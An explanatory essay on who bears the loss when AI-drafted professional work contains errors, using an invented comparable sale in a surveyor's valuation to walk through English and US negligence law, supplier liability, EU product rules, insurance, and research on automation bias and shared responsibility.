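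Courts sanction lawyers to protect the justice system, so they can act even if nobody has lost money. English judges can reprimand a lawyer, make the lawyer pay costs, strike out a case, start contempt proceedings, or refer the lawyer to a regulator or the police. The costs order is the closest of these to compensation, but it covers only legal costs wasted by the lawyer's conduct. Professional regulators decide whether someone should keep practising, and on what terms. To recover damages, a person must prove duty, breach, causation and loss.

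An error can lead to a sanction against a professional without giving the client a good claim for damages. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Transcript of judgment re contempt M00DD215* (2026) concerns a small claim about the return of goods. The claimant's solicitors filed three documents with incorrect citations, and the judge suspected that AI had produced them. The claimant's appeal partly succeeded, so she would find it hard to prove that the citations had cost her anything. The court still held a hearing into the solicitors' conduct on its own initiative.

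Claims for damages may follow. Gatehouse Chambers' *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026) predicts an "inevitable rise" in a new kind of negligence claim after Cork v Smith. The best-documented cases so far are about sanctions, but a client who loses money on a bad contract or valuation may take years to discover why, and may then settle privately. Deloitte gave the Australian government a refund without a court judgment.

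### The buyer's £60,000

In the surveyor example, duty is the easiest part of a claim to establish. The surveyor owes the lender a duty under their contract, and owes the buyer one under *Smith v Bush*, assuming this is an ordinary home, the buyer's fees helped pay for the valuation, and the surveyor knew the buyer would probably rely on it. An individual surveyor can owe this duty as well as the firm. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), the Court of Appeal held an employed surveyor personally liable to a house buyer after his employer became insolvent.

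An invented sale does not establish breach by itself. Lord Templeman explained in Mrs Smith's case that valuers are liable only for errors an average valuer would not have made, and only if the error left the valuation materially above what the house was worth. Courts accept that competent valuers disagree, and in *K/S Lincoln v CB Richard Ellis Hotels* (2010) the judge put the acceptable margin for a standard house at about 5% either way. If the true value is £340,000, valuations from £323,000 to £357,000 are acceptable. The surveyor's £400,000 is nearly 18% too high, and signing the report without looking up the third sale was careless.

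If the invented sale had raised the valuation only to £350,000, the buyer would probably lose the claim, even though the surveyor would have been just as careless. Negligence law therefore gives surveyors no reason to fear an invented sale that barely changes the valuation.

To prove causation, the buyer has to show that an accurate report would have changed the purchase. This could be difficult, because the buyer had already agreed a price and took the report as confirmation that the price was fair. A buyer who badly wanted the house might have paid £400,000 anyway.

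The loan may provide better evidence. Suppose the lender offers 80% of its valuation. It lends £320,000 on a valuation of £400,000, but would have lent only £272,000 on a valuation of £340,000. If the buyer couldn't have found another £48,000, they couldn't have bought at £400,000, whether or not they ever read the report.

The loss is normally the price paid minus the true value on the day of purchase, which is £60,000 in the example. A buyer who pays more than the valuation may recover less than this. In isurv's *Hardy v Wamsley-Lewis*, a buyer paid £4,600 for a house that a surveyor had valued at £4,300 but was worth £3,500. The court awarded £800 instead of £1,100, because the buyer hadn't relied on the valuation for the last £300. If the surveyor in the example had valued the house at £390,000, the same reasoning would reduce the damages to £50,000.

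The lender may have lost nothing. If the buyer keeps paying the mortgage, the lender gets its money back with interest. If the buyer stops paying at once and the house sells for £340,000, the sale covers the £320,000 loan, leaving aside interest and costs. With a loan of £360,000, the same sale would leave the lender £20,000 short.

A fall in house prices would increase that loss, but the surveyor might not be liable for all of it. If the house sold for only £290,000, the lender would be £70,000 short on the £360,000 loan. Under *South Australia Asset Management Corporation v York Montague* (1996), the surveyor's liability would normally stop at £60,000, the amount of the overvaluation.

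### If the report carries a disclaimer

A disclaimer of responsibility to the buyer may not protect the surveyor. Mrs Smith had signed a form containing one, and her copy of the report repeated it in red lettering. The House of Lords refused to enforce it because the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 allowed a business to exclude liability for financial harm caused by carelessness only if doing so was reasonable, and the surveyors could not show that it was.

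Lord Griffiths considered whether the two sides had equal bargaining power, whether the buyer could realistically get advice elsewhere, how difficult the work was, and who could better bear the loss. Surveyors carry insurance and can spread its cost over all their customers, while one bad valuation could ruin a buyer.

The surveyors' lawyer pointed out that buyers could now pay for protection. Abbey National, Mrs Smith's building society, had begun to offer a report for which the valuer accepted liability, for an extra £100 on a £20,000 house and £200 on a £200,000 one. Few buyers chose it, but that may not mean they did not value the protection. Lord Templeman noted that the valuer did no extra work for the higher fee, and he was not surprised that most people refused to pay it.

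The Consumer Rights Act 2015 now requires disclaimers aimed at consumers to be fair, and a court applying it would probably reach the same result for an ordinary home buyer. Disclaimers between businesses are more likely to be upheld. Lord Griffiths accepted that an adviser might reasonably limit or exclude liability when "breathtaking sums of money" depend on the advice and no insurance could cover them.

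### If the report has a disclosure label

If the surveyor discloses that AI helped to draft the report but includes no disclaimer, the disclosure probably doesn't change the surveyor's liability to the buyer. The surveyor has still signed the report and presented the valuation as a professional opinion, and the buyer has no reason to think that nobody checked the comparables.

A more specific label might state that a model supplied the third sale and that the surveyor has not looked it up. The surveyor could then argue that they merely passed on AI output and that the buyer was unreasonable to rely on that sale. But the surveyor also used the sale to reach the £400,000 valuation and signed that figure, so the argument is much stronger for the sale than for the valuation.

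A court might also treat a label such as "AI-generated and unverified" as a disclaimer. In *Smith v Bush*, the House of Lords rejected the Court of Appeal's reasoning in the Harris case, which would have let a valuer avoid the 1977 Act by stating in advance that no duty existed. The Lords asked instead whether there would have been a duty without the notice. If the AI label were enough to remove the duty, professionals could avoid consumer protection law by putting it on every document. No English court is known to have decided when such a label is an honest description of the work and when it is an unfair disclaimer.

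Leaving the label off could give the lender another complaint, since the taskforce thinks hiding AI use from a client may itself be a breach. The lender would still have to show that a label would have prevented its loss. That could be hard to prove, because readers in the experiments on labels often trusted the writer less but didn't act very differently.

### If the reader is someone the surveyor never expected

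Suppose the buyer sells the house two years later and gives the next buyer a copy of the old report, which leads them to overpay. Lord Griffiths would not have extended the surveyor's duty to later purchasers, and *Caparo* supports the same conclusion. The surveyor prepared the report for one mortgage and one sale, and did not know about the later buyer or sale.

American courts would probably agree about the new owner but might disagree about the original buyer. In *Sage v. Blagg Appraisal* (2009), an Arizona appeal court held that a valuer working for a lender can be liable to the home buyer under section 552. Under New York's accountants' rule, the buyer would also need to show some conduct linking the valuer to the buyer. The table assumes that the surveyor knew the original buyer would see and rely on the report.

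| Person who relied on the valuation | England | Section 552 | New York's accountants' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender that hired the surveyor | Can sue | Can sue | Can sue |
| Original buyer of an ordinary home | Can usually sue | Can probably sue | Only with conduct linking the surveyor to the buyer |
| Person who buys the house later | Probably cannot sue | Probably cannot sue | Almost certainly cannot sue |

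The new owner might have a claim against a second surveyor, who valued the house for the new sale. Suppose this surveyor found the invented comparable in the old report and repeated it without checking. The second surveyor owes a duty to the new lender and probably to the new owner. If a competent surveyor would have looked up the comparable sale, it would be no defence that the error came from another professional's signed report.

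## How is the loss divided among developer, professional and reader?

A surveyor who has to compensate a lender or a buyer may want to recover some of the money from the company that supplied the AI. The invented sale came from that company's product, but the company is often the hardest party in the chain to sue.

### General-purpose models and specialist tools

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce distinguishes developers of general-purpose models from companies that sell tools for one kind of work. A&O Shearman explain that the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Such a model has so many possible uses that it may be difficult to show that the developer should have foreseen a particular one.

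A company that sells a narrow tool knows what its customers will do with it. The taskforce's example is software that helps radiologists read scans. The developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to contain errors, that radiologists would find them hard to detect, and that they would cause harm. Whittaker (2026), in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, calls such a developer "likely to be liable". Whittaker belonged to the expert group that supported the taskforce, but "may" seems safer because so much depends on what the developer knew.

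Professional drafting falls between the two examples. Developers of general-purpose chatbots know that many professionals draft with them, so they would struggle to argue that this use is unforeseeable. Mandagere (2026) writes in *You could be liable for not using AI* that these developers may owe a duty when a foreseeable use causes foreseeable harm. A developer would probably answer that it expects professionals to check what they sign.

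The surveyor's signature helps the developer in another way. According to Pinsent Masons, the law firm from the Cork case, the taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input. A surveyor who edits and signs a draft has provided that input, at least formally, even if the review took two minutes.

### Errors that professionals struggle to detect

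The radiology example ties the supplier's liability to the professional's catch rate. Suppose a supplier tests its valuation tool with surveyors and finds that they catch 60% of mistyped prices but only 7% of invented sales. It then knows that it can't rely on surveyors to keep invented sales from reaching lenders, because nearly all of them will get through. A lower catch rate strengthens the argument that the supplier owes a duty. It also weakens the argument against the surveyor, because it is not usually negligent to miss an error that most competent surveyors would miss.

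Refusing to run the test wouldn't protect the supplier, because a court would also consider what the supplier should have known. But a low catch rate doesn't prove that an error was hard to detect. An invented sale is hard to notice by reading the report but easy to expose by looking it up. If 93% of surveyors miss it because they skip the lookup, a judge might blame them and find that the supplier was entitled to expect better. The supplier has less of an excuse when the report omits a real sale, since even a careful search can fail to find it.

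The lender and the buyer face a bigger obstacle. The radiology example concerns physical injury, whereas they have lost only money, so they would need the kind of special link to the supplier that *Hedley Byrne* requires. A&O Shearman report the taskforce's view that a developer is unlikely to be "making a statement" even to the people who use its chatbot. A buyer who has never seen the tool has a weaker link to the developer than those users do.

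The surveyor may have a better claim than the buyer, because a supplier can make implied promises to its customers about a tool's testing or accuracy. A lawyer who bought a research tool because its maker advertised it as free of hallucinations, and then lost money because of one, could argue that the advertisement itself was a false statement.

Suppliers can also take on a duty through their own conduct. The taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to have assumed a duty if it has issued updates to deal with risks of harm. A&O Shearman find this surprising, since it seems to punish developers for fixing problems. They expect the effect to be small, because a developer that stops issuing updates makes harm more likely and may breach any duty it already has.

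### A comparison with prescription drugs

American courts have long dealt with products that reach people through a professional. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most states follow, a drug company can usually meet its duty to warn patients about a prescription drug by adequately warning the doctor who prescribes it. The rationale is that the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risks. If the company gave a proper warning and the doctor ignored it, the patient normally has to sue the doctor.

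An AI supplier could make the same argument about a surveyor it had warned to check the output. But the doctrine protects a company only if its warnings are adequate. Mandagere notes that the taskforce cites a Canadian case, *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), as an example of splitting liability between a doctor and a supplier. Ms Hollis's breast implant had ruptured, and the Supreme Court of Canada held the manufacturer liable because it had not adequately warned doctors of that risk. The court decided that a manufacturer can rely on the doctor only if the doctor knows nearly as much about the risk as the manufacturer does. By that standard, a supplier that did not disclose its error rates could not rely on the surveyor.

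The analogy is weak in several places. A doctor can watch for the risk named in a drug warning, such as internal bleeding, but a surveyor who reads "AI can make mistakes" still doesn't know which of three sales to look up. The doctrine also covers only failures to warn, so a company that sells a contaminated pill can't defend itself by showing that it warned the doctor about side effects. A false entry in a single draft is more like a contaminated pill than a side effect.

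Another difference favours the supplier, because a surveyor can delete an invented sale from an AI draft, whereas a doctor can't remove contamination from a pill. Clients pay surveyors partly to catch such errors. Patients need a doctor to obtain a prescription drug, but anyone can ask a chatbot what a house is worth. When no professional is involved, the supplier has no learned intermediary to warn.

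### Contracts that push the loss onto the professional

In most disputes between businesses, the contract will matter more than any of this. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that loses millions in sales because an AI system underestimates Christmas demand. Whether the retailer can recover the money from the supplier depends mainly on what the supplier promised and how far the contract limits its liability. The contract might also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's loss.

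EM Law (2026) describes typical terms under which the AI supplier doesn't guarantee that the output is accurate, and the customer accepts that the output is not professional advice and takes sole responsibility for verifying it. Between businesses, such terms can also create a contractual estoppel, which stops customers from later denying what they agreed to. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable exclusion in a supplier's standard terms, but a firm of surveyors will find it harder than a home buyer to persuade a judge that it had no choice but to accept them.

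A&O Shearman describe companies that build tools on other companies' models as the "squeezed middle", because they may be liable to their customers without being able to recover the money from the model's developer. A surveyor who uses such a tool can be in a worse position. *Smith v Bush* makes it difficult for the surveyor to disclaim liability to an ordinary home buyer, yet the surveyor may already have accepted the supplier's disclaimer by clicking a button, and would then bear the loss.

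The disclaimer doesn't bind the buyer, who never agreed to it, but this helps the buyer only if the supplier owed the buyer a duty.

### Recovering a share from another wrongdoer

If two people are each liable for the whole of the same loss, the claimant can collect all of it from either one. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets the one who pays recover a share from the other. The court has no formula for setting the shares and decides what is just and equitable, considering how responsible each person was for the damage.

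The Act applies only if the other party is also liable to the person who suffered the loss. If the supplier owed the buyer no duty, the surveyor can't recover a contribution from it, however bad the tool was, and must rely on the contract instead. But Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) point out in *New tech old law part 2* that the contract may limit or prevent a contribution claim that would otherwise succeed.

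Causation is usually easy to establish when one error passes along a chain. The buyer would not have overpaid if the tool had not invented the sale, or if the surveyor had looked it up, so both failures count as causes under the ordinary test.

The ordinary test can fail when several errors add up. Suppose a house is worth £355,000, and an AI supplier, a surveyor and a firm that measures floor areas each carelessly add £15,000 to the valuation, bringing it to £400,000. The buyer can borrow enough to go ahead if the valuation is at least £380,000. If any one of the errors had not been made, the valuation would still have been £385,000, so each wrongdoer can argue that the purchase would have happened without its mistake.

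The principle of material contribution can stop all three from escaping liability. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), it can apply when several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to the same harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The claimant then has to show only that a party's breach materially contributed to the damage. The taskforce's example is two waste plants, one of them using AI, that together pollute a river. Courts have mostly used the principle in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases. The Supreme Court has recently endorsed it more generally, but applying it to an overpriced house would be new.

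Missing records can also affect who pays. If nobody kept the AI draft, the buyer may be unable to prove where the false sale came from. Mandagere explains that when a defendant's breach has made something hard to prove, courts can judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The taskforce suggests that this could apply to a professional who should have recorded in writing whether an output was reliable. The RICS standard requires such a record, so courts could take this approach with a surveyor who has none.

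### Duties that a hospital cannot hand over

Sometimes an AI tool is wrong even though both the professional and their employer took reasonable care. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) considers a doctor who reasonably relied on an AI system that gave a wrong answer. The doctor was not negligent, so a patient's claim against them would fail.

The patient may still have a claim against the hospital. An organisation with a non-delegable duty can give the work to someone else but remains liable if that person does it carelessly. In the taskforce's example, an NHS trust buys a diagnostic tool, and a fault in the tool harms a patient. The trust can be liable even if it took every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. The patient doesn't need to work out which company in the supply chain made the mistake.

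The protection may be incomplete. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin summarise the leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), as making an organisation liable for the negligence of whoever it gave the work to. A patient might therefore receive no compensation if the tool failed in a way its developer could not reasonably have prevented.

Non-delegable duties are also rare. They can arise in hospitals, schools, prisons and care homes, where people depend on an organisation to keep them safe, but a firm of surveyors is unlikely to owe one to a house buyer. If the surveyor was careful and the supplier owed no duty, the buyer bears the loss. The taskforce says that where nobody is at fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls", in a passage quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

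### When the reader was careless too

Contributory negligence reduces a claimant's damages when their own carelessness contributed to the loss. Mishcon de Reya give the taskforce's example of someone who asks AI for a driving route and follows it even though they know it leads through serious hazards another route would avoid. A court would probably reduce the driver's damages.

Bishop and Richards-Gaskin expect two facts to matter most: whether the user was a business, and how far anyone verified the output. An ordinary home buyer who trusts a signed valuation is doing what most buyers do, as the House of Lords accepted in *Smith v Bush*. A lender is in a weaker position because it has staff who can check a valuation and rules about when they should. In *Platform Home Loans v Oyston Shipways* (1999), a lender's damages for a negligent valuation were subject to a 20% reduction because it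 had lent imprudently.

A claimant's carelessness can also defeat the claim completely, as it did for the lender in *NRAM v Steel*. If a lender ignored a label stating that nobody had looked up the third sale, either outcome could become more likely.

### Dividing a £300,000 loss

Suppose a lender loses £300,000 on a loan for an office building because an AI-drafted valuation included an invented sale. The surveyor signed the report without looking up the sale. The lender's own rules required someone to check the comparable sales for a loan of this size, and nobody did. The tool's supplier had promoted it directly to lenders as accurate, so this lender can argue that the supplier also owed it a duty of care. Assume the surveyor can be liable for the whole £300,000.

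A judge decides that the lender was 20% at fault, so it bears £60,000 of the £300,000 loss and can recover £240,000. The judge finds the surveyor and the supplier liable and divides responsibility between them 75:25, so the surveyor's share is £180,000 and the supplier's is £60,000. The surveyor therefore bears 60% of the original loss, and the supplier and the lender bear 20% each.

The lender can collect the full £240,000 from the surveyor instead of collecting the two shares separately. The surveyor then has to recover £60,000 from the supplier. If the supplier has gone out of business, the surveyor bears that £60,000 as well.

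Now suppose the judge decides that the supplier owed the lender no duty. The lender still recovers £240,000, but the surveyor pays all of it and has no right to a contribution. That is a third more than the surveyor paid before, although the surveyor was no more careless.

| Finding | Lender bears | Surveyor bears | Supplier bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyor and supplier are both liable | £60,000 | £180,000 | £60,000 |
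| Supplier owed no duty | £60,000 | £240,000 | £0 |
| Supplier is liable, but the surveyor was careful | £60,000 | £0 | £240,000 |
| Surveyor was careful and the supplier owed no duty | £300,000 | £0 | £0 |

In the first row, the surveyor would bear £228,000 if the contract validly capped the supplier's liability to the surveyor at £12,000, including any contribution.

These percentages are invented, and another judge could reasonably choose different ones. But the second row is probably closer to the usual result than the first, because few suppliers will have dealt with the lender. A supplier that hasn't has less financial reason to prevent invented sales, though it could still lose customers over them.

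### Why Europe's new product rules do not cover the lost money

New European rules make it easier to sue software companies, but not for this kind of loss. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product has to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes it too difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

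Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and that member states must write it into national law by 9 December. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so.

Suppose an AI scribe invents an aspirin allergy, the doctor signs the note, and another doctor later withholds aspirin during a heart attack. Under the directive, if the patient can show that the scribe was defective and caused an injury, neither the first doctor's failure to correct the note nor a disclaimer in the scribe's terms reduces what the manufacturer owes the patient. A company that sells the scribe under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, even if someone else built it.

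The manufacturer would have one promising defence. It could argue that a false sentence in a note caused the patient's injury, and that the sentence is information, which the directive excludes from its definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided, under the previous directive, that harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The patient would answer that the defective product is the software that wrote the sentence. Courts have yet to decide which argument is right for AI drafts.

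The directive doesn't cover the lender's or the buyer's loss. It compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, and expressly leaves purely financial losses to other laws. The buyer's loss is purely financial, because the house is undamaged but was worth less than the buyer paid. The directive also defines a defective product as one that is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a false sale price puts nobody in danger. The lender is also excluded because it is a company, and the directive compensates only individuals.

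English law covers even less. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes liability without fault, but it probably doesn't apply to software sold on its own. Clyde & Co say a smart fridge with built-in AI may be covered, but a standalone AI system is unlikely to be. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, is reviewing the Act.

A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that socialist and green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the EU already had enough regulation.

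Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that American courts extend the duty of care to financial harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. A model that invents a comparable sale might qualify, since a surveyor who knowingly did the same would be committing fraud. But Cardozo's warning about indeterminate liability applies even more strongly to a model that writes for millions of users.

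### Whether insurance pays

A surveyor who owes a lender £240,000 and has no insurance that covers AI errors may be unable to pay. The lender could then lose most of its money even if it wins its case.

Professional indemnity insurance usually covers claims that a firm gave a client negligent advice. Law360's *AI chatbot liability gaps in UK professional indemnity and cyber insurance* (2025) reports that this insurance typically doesn't cover misinformation that an AI system gives a customer directly, and that lawyers attribute the gap to standard exclusions written before these chatbots existed. A surveyor who signs an AI-drafted valuation becomes liable for it, but the valuation looks like ordinary professional advice, so it is more likely to be covered than an estimate from a chatbot on the firm's website.

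Many policies may not mention AI. Clyde & Co call this "silent AI" and advise insurers to review their wording. The omission could help the surveyor today, since a policy that covers negligent advice may cover it however the surveyor produced it. An insurer that adds an AI exclusion at the next renewal would remove that protection. Indemnity policies generally cover claims made during the policy year, so the exclusion could also affect reports the surveyor has already signed.

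Insurers have particular reason to worry about AI because one fault can cause many claims. Suppose a flaw in a valuation tool leads a firm to sign ten faulty reports, each costing it £240,000, and its policy pays up to £1 million per claim. If the insurer must treat these as ten claims, the policy covers all £2.4 million, apart from any excess. If the policy wording combines losses with a common cause into one claim, the insurer pays £1 million and the firm has to find the other £1.4 million.

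## Does accountability weaken when many people handle the work?

People who say that responsibility weakens along a chain may mean either that each person takes less care because others share the job, or that nobody can fairly be blamed afterwards because so many people were involved. Either can be true without the other. In *Lacey*, several lawyers left the citation check to someone else, but Wilner had no difficulty deciding that both firms should pay.

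### Bystanders to a seizure

Research on shared responsibility draws heavily on an experiment reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968). New York University students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and one speaker seemed to have a severe seizure. Some students believed that only they could hear it, while others believed that one or four more people were listening. None could tell how any other listeners were reacting.

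When students thought they were alone with the victim, 85% went for help before the voice cut out, compared with 62% when they thought one other person was listening and 31% when they thought four others were. Darley and Latané suggest that the listeners shared the responsibility and any blame, and that each could assume somebody else had already gone for help. Those who stayed put weren't indifferent, and many had trembling hands. The students said the other listeners hadn't affected what they did, which is a reason to be wary of professionals' own accounts of why they skipped a check.

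The victim's chance of getting help changed much less than each listener's chance of helping. One person alone gives the victim an 85% chance. If listeners act independently, two people who each have a 62% chance of helping give an 86% chance that at least one will, and five people at 31% give 84%. Help came more slowly in the larger groups, however. If the same pattern held for a document, adding four reviewers to the first would not make it more likely that someone acts on a problem.

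The groups were small, with 13 students in the smallest. The experiment was also inspired by newspaper reports that 38 people watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and did nothing. *Bystander Apathy* notes that these reports were inaccurate, but adds that the error doesn't invalidate the research. Bystanders often do help. Philpot and colleagues (2020) examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten.

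Accountability may weaken less when surveyors review a valuation than when bystanders overhear a seizure, because checking is part of a surveyor's job and a surveyor can ask a colleague whether anyone has looked up the third sale. But it could also weaken more, because a seizure is obvious, whereas a reviewer who checks too little may never learn that they missed something.

### Two people watching one machine

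Experiments with automated systems are closer to the case of an AI draft. In one that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, 144 students flew simple simulated flights, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. An automated aid announced events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, but the students' gauges and map were always correct.

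The pairs did no better than the people working alone. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two people had each missed 31% of the events independently, a pair would have missed only about 10%. Participants who were told beforehand how people over-rely on such aids followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing unannounced events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in a journal article.

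Only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot also had a sheet of multiplication problems to work through. Distraction might therefore explain the result, so it doesn't establish that the second person made people careless.

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested for it. Participants monitored an automated process while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. The researchers told some of those with partners that only the team's result would count, and others that they would each get feedback on their own performance.

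People who expected feedback only on their team's result made fewer checks and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone. Two of them together did no better than one person working alone. Those who expected individual feedback performed about as well as people working alone, so two of them together did better than one. Since the task was the same and only the expected feedback differed, this is good evidence that lower motivation caused the drop in performance.

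### Checking after someone reliable

Reviewers of briefs and valuations usually work one after another. Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied this arrangement with people double-checking the quality of chemical products. When the first checker made almost no errors, the second gradually checked less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people checking alone.

How carefully people check work depends on how good the first checker seems to be. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier studies found no loafing when people checked after a moderately reliable partner, and that a poor partner can make people work harder. People may therefore check least after the colleagues they trust most. The K&L Gates partner in *Lacey* and Poulton in the Cork case both relied on a colleague in this way.

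The first checker can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone. The others received boards with defects already marked, apparently by an industrial robot but in fact by the researchers. The marks covered every defect in the first 240 images but missed five in the last 80. Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five, and students given the marked boards found 3.30.

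Both groups appeared to work equally hard. They uncovered about nine-tenths of each image, took similar amounts of time and felt similarly responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people working after the robot inspected the boards less attentively. If so, a firm couldn't detect the problem by timing its reviewers or asking whether they feel responsible.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The reported significance level appears to come from a one-sided test, and the difference would probably miss the usual threshold on a two-sided one. Social loafing also may not explain the difference. People working alone had 96 defects to find, whereas those working after the robot had only five that it hadn't marked, and rare targets are easier to miss. The people working after the robot also had no practice at finding defects it had missed. But a surveyor reviewing drafts from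 a model that is usually right has the same disadvantages.

Studies of AI-drafted text offer more evidence about how responsible reviewers feel than about how many errors they catch. Hazra and colleagues report that people editing abstracts felt equally responsible for checking AI and human text, and put more weight on checking when AI had written it. *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition* (2025) argues, by contrast, that people who feel a text isn't theirs will watch less closely for errors. The circuit-board experiment suggests that reviewers could feel fully responsible and still miss more errors. A direct test would plant errors in AI drafts and compare how many are caught by people reviewing alone and by people who know that a colleague will check after them.

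### Does being answerable make people careful?

If people loaf because nobody will notice their contribution, making them individually answerable should help. Experiments with students mostly support this. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with help from an automated aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found that students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance.

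By contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more, but they may simply have been more careful people.

Pilots already know that their decisions matter, which may be why the extra demand achieved little. A surveyor who has signed thousands of reports is probably more like the pilots than the students, so one more signature may not make the surveyor check harder. Cymek's participants expected to learn how well they had done, and signing a report doesn't provide that feedback.

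### Many hands and a gap in responsibility

Philosophers have asked whether anyone can fairly be blamed when many people, or a machine, contribute to a harm. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the outcome.

The police report on Maccabi's supporters fits this description well, because it went from a Copilot search through several officers to the safety group. But Thompson argued that we can still judge individuals in such cases by what they contributed, and by whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

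In the Cork case, Lawyer A went ahead despite the AI program's warnings, while Poulton and Cottee didn't know that AI was involved. That excuses them for not suspecting a hallucination, but not for failing to look up a rule they were about to quote to a court. Their failures were different, and blaming one person doesn't reduce the blame the others deserve, because moral blame, unlike shares of a damages award, doesn't have to add up to 100%.

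In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability in computing: dividing work among many hands, treating bugs as inevitable, using the computer as a scapegoat, and owning software without accepting liability for it. All four apply to AI drafts. Suppliers warn that models make mistakes, and they disclaim responsibility for those mistakes. Users who pass on an invented citation can blame the software. Sign-off removes that excuse because the signer has adopted the text as their own, but it leaves the supplier's disclaimer in place.

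Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it seems unfair to blame either the manufacturer or the operator for what a learning machine does if neither can predict or control it.

This fits only part of the surveyor's case. Nobody could have predicted that the model would invent that particular sale, but the surveyor only needed to look it up before signing. An AI draft doesn't affect the lender until someone passes it on, so a person has a chance to control the outcome that they wouldn't have if a machine acted by itself. The argument applies better to a missing sale that even a careful search would not have found. Perhaps nobody is to blame then, but people also cause losses without fault when no machine is involved.

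### When the nearest human takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish was more concerned with who gets blamed than with whether blame disappears. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples was the crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on the pilots.

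Someone who has to approve AI drafts at a pace set by a manager fits this description much better than a surveyor who has a free afternoon, access to the sales register and the right to delete any sentence, because such a surveyor has too much control.

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) gives some support to Elish's concern. It concludes that when a system is far more capable than its user, managers and other outsiders may overestimate how much the user contributed. They may then hold the user responsible for a bad outcome even though the user was right to trust the system.

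### Signing without time to check

Sign-off partly solves the problem of many hands. However many people worked on the valuation, the lender knows who signed it. On this view, a longer chain doesn't weaken accountability, because all of it rests with the signatory.

Some doctors already expect to remain responsible for decisions that involve AI. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought that if a patient died after a doctor left a decision to a machine, the doctor would still be at fault. In *Implementation challenges of artificial intelligence (AI) in primary care*, a London general practitioner described a tool that estimates the risk of cancer. At first it seemed to take responsibility away from the GP, who then realised that doctors still had to act on its estimates.

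Blame can be unfair even when it is clear who signed the work. Suppose a firm expects a surveyor to sign 40 AI-drafted reports in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. Reading a report takes eight minutes and looking up its three comparables takes another nine, so the surveyor can properly check only 28 of them. If the invented sale is in one of the other 12, the manager who set the target deserves much of the blame.

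The surveyor is still partly to blame. They could have signed 28 reports and refused to sign the rest, and by signing all 40 they let lenders believe that someone had checked every report. How much blame they deserve depends on whether they could realistically have refused. A partner in the firm probably could, but a newly qualified surveyor might lose their job for refusing.

Signers may also lack the evidence they need to check a draft. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes a weak form of automation bias, in which people follow a system without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it, and calls this plausibly negligent. A surveyor can readily consult the sales register, but a doctor who signs an AI-drafted note of a colleague's consultation, with no recording or transcript, has nothing to compare it with. The doctor could send the note back to the colleague,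 but can't honestly claim, by signing it, to have verified its contents.

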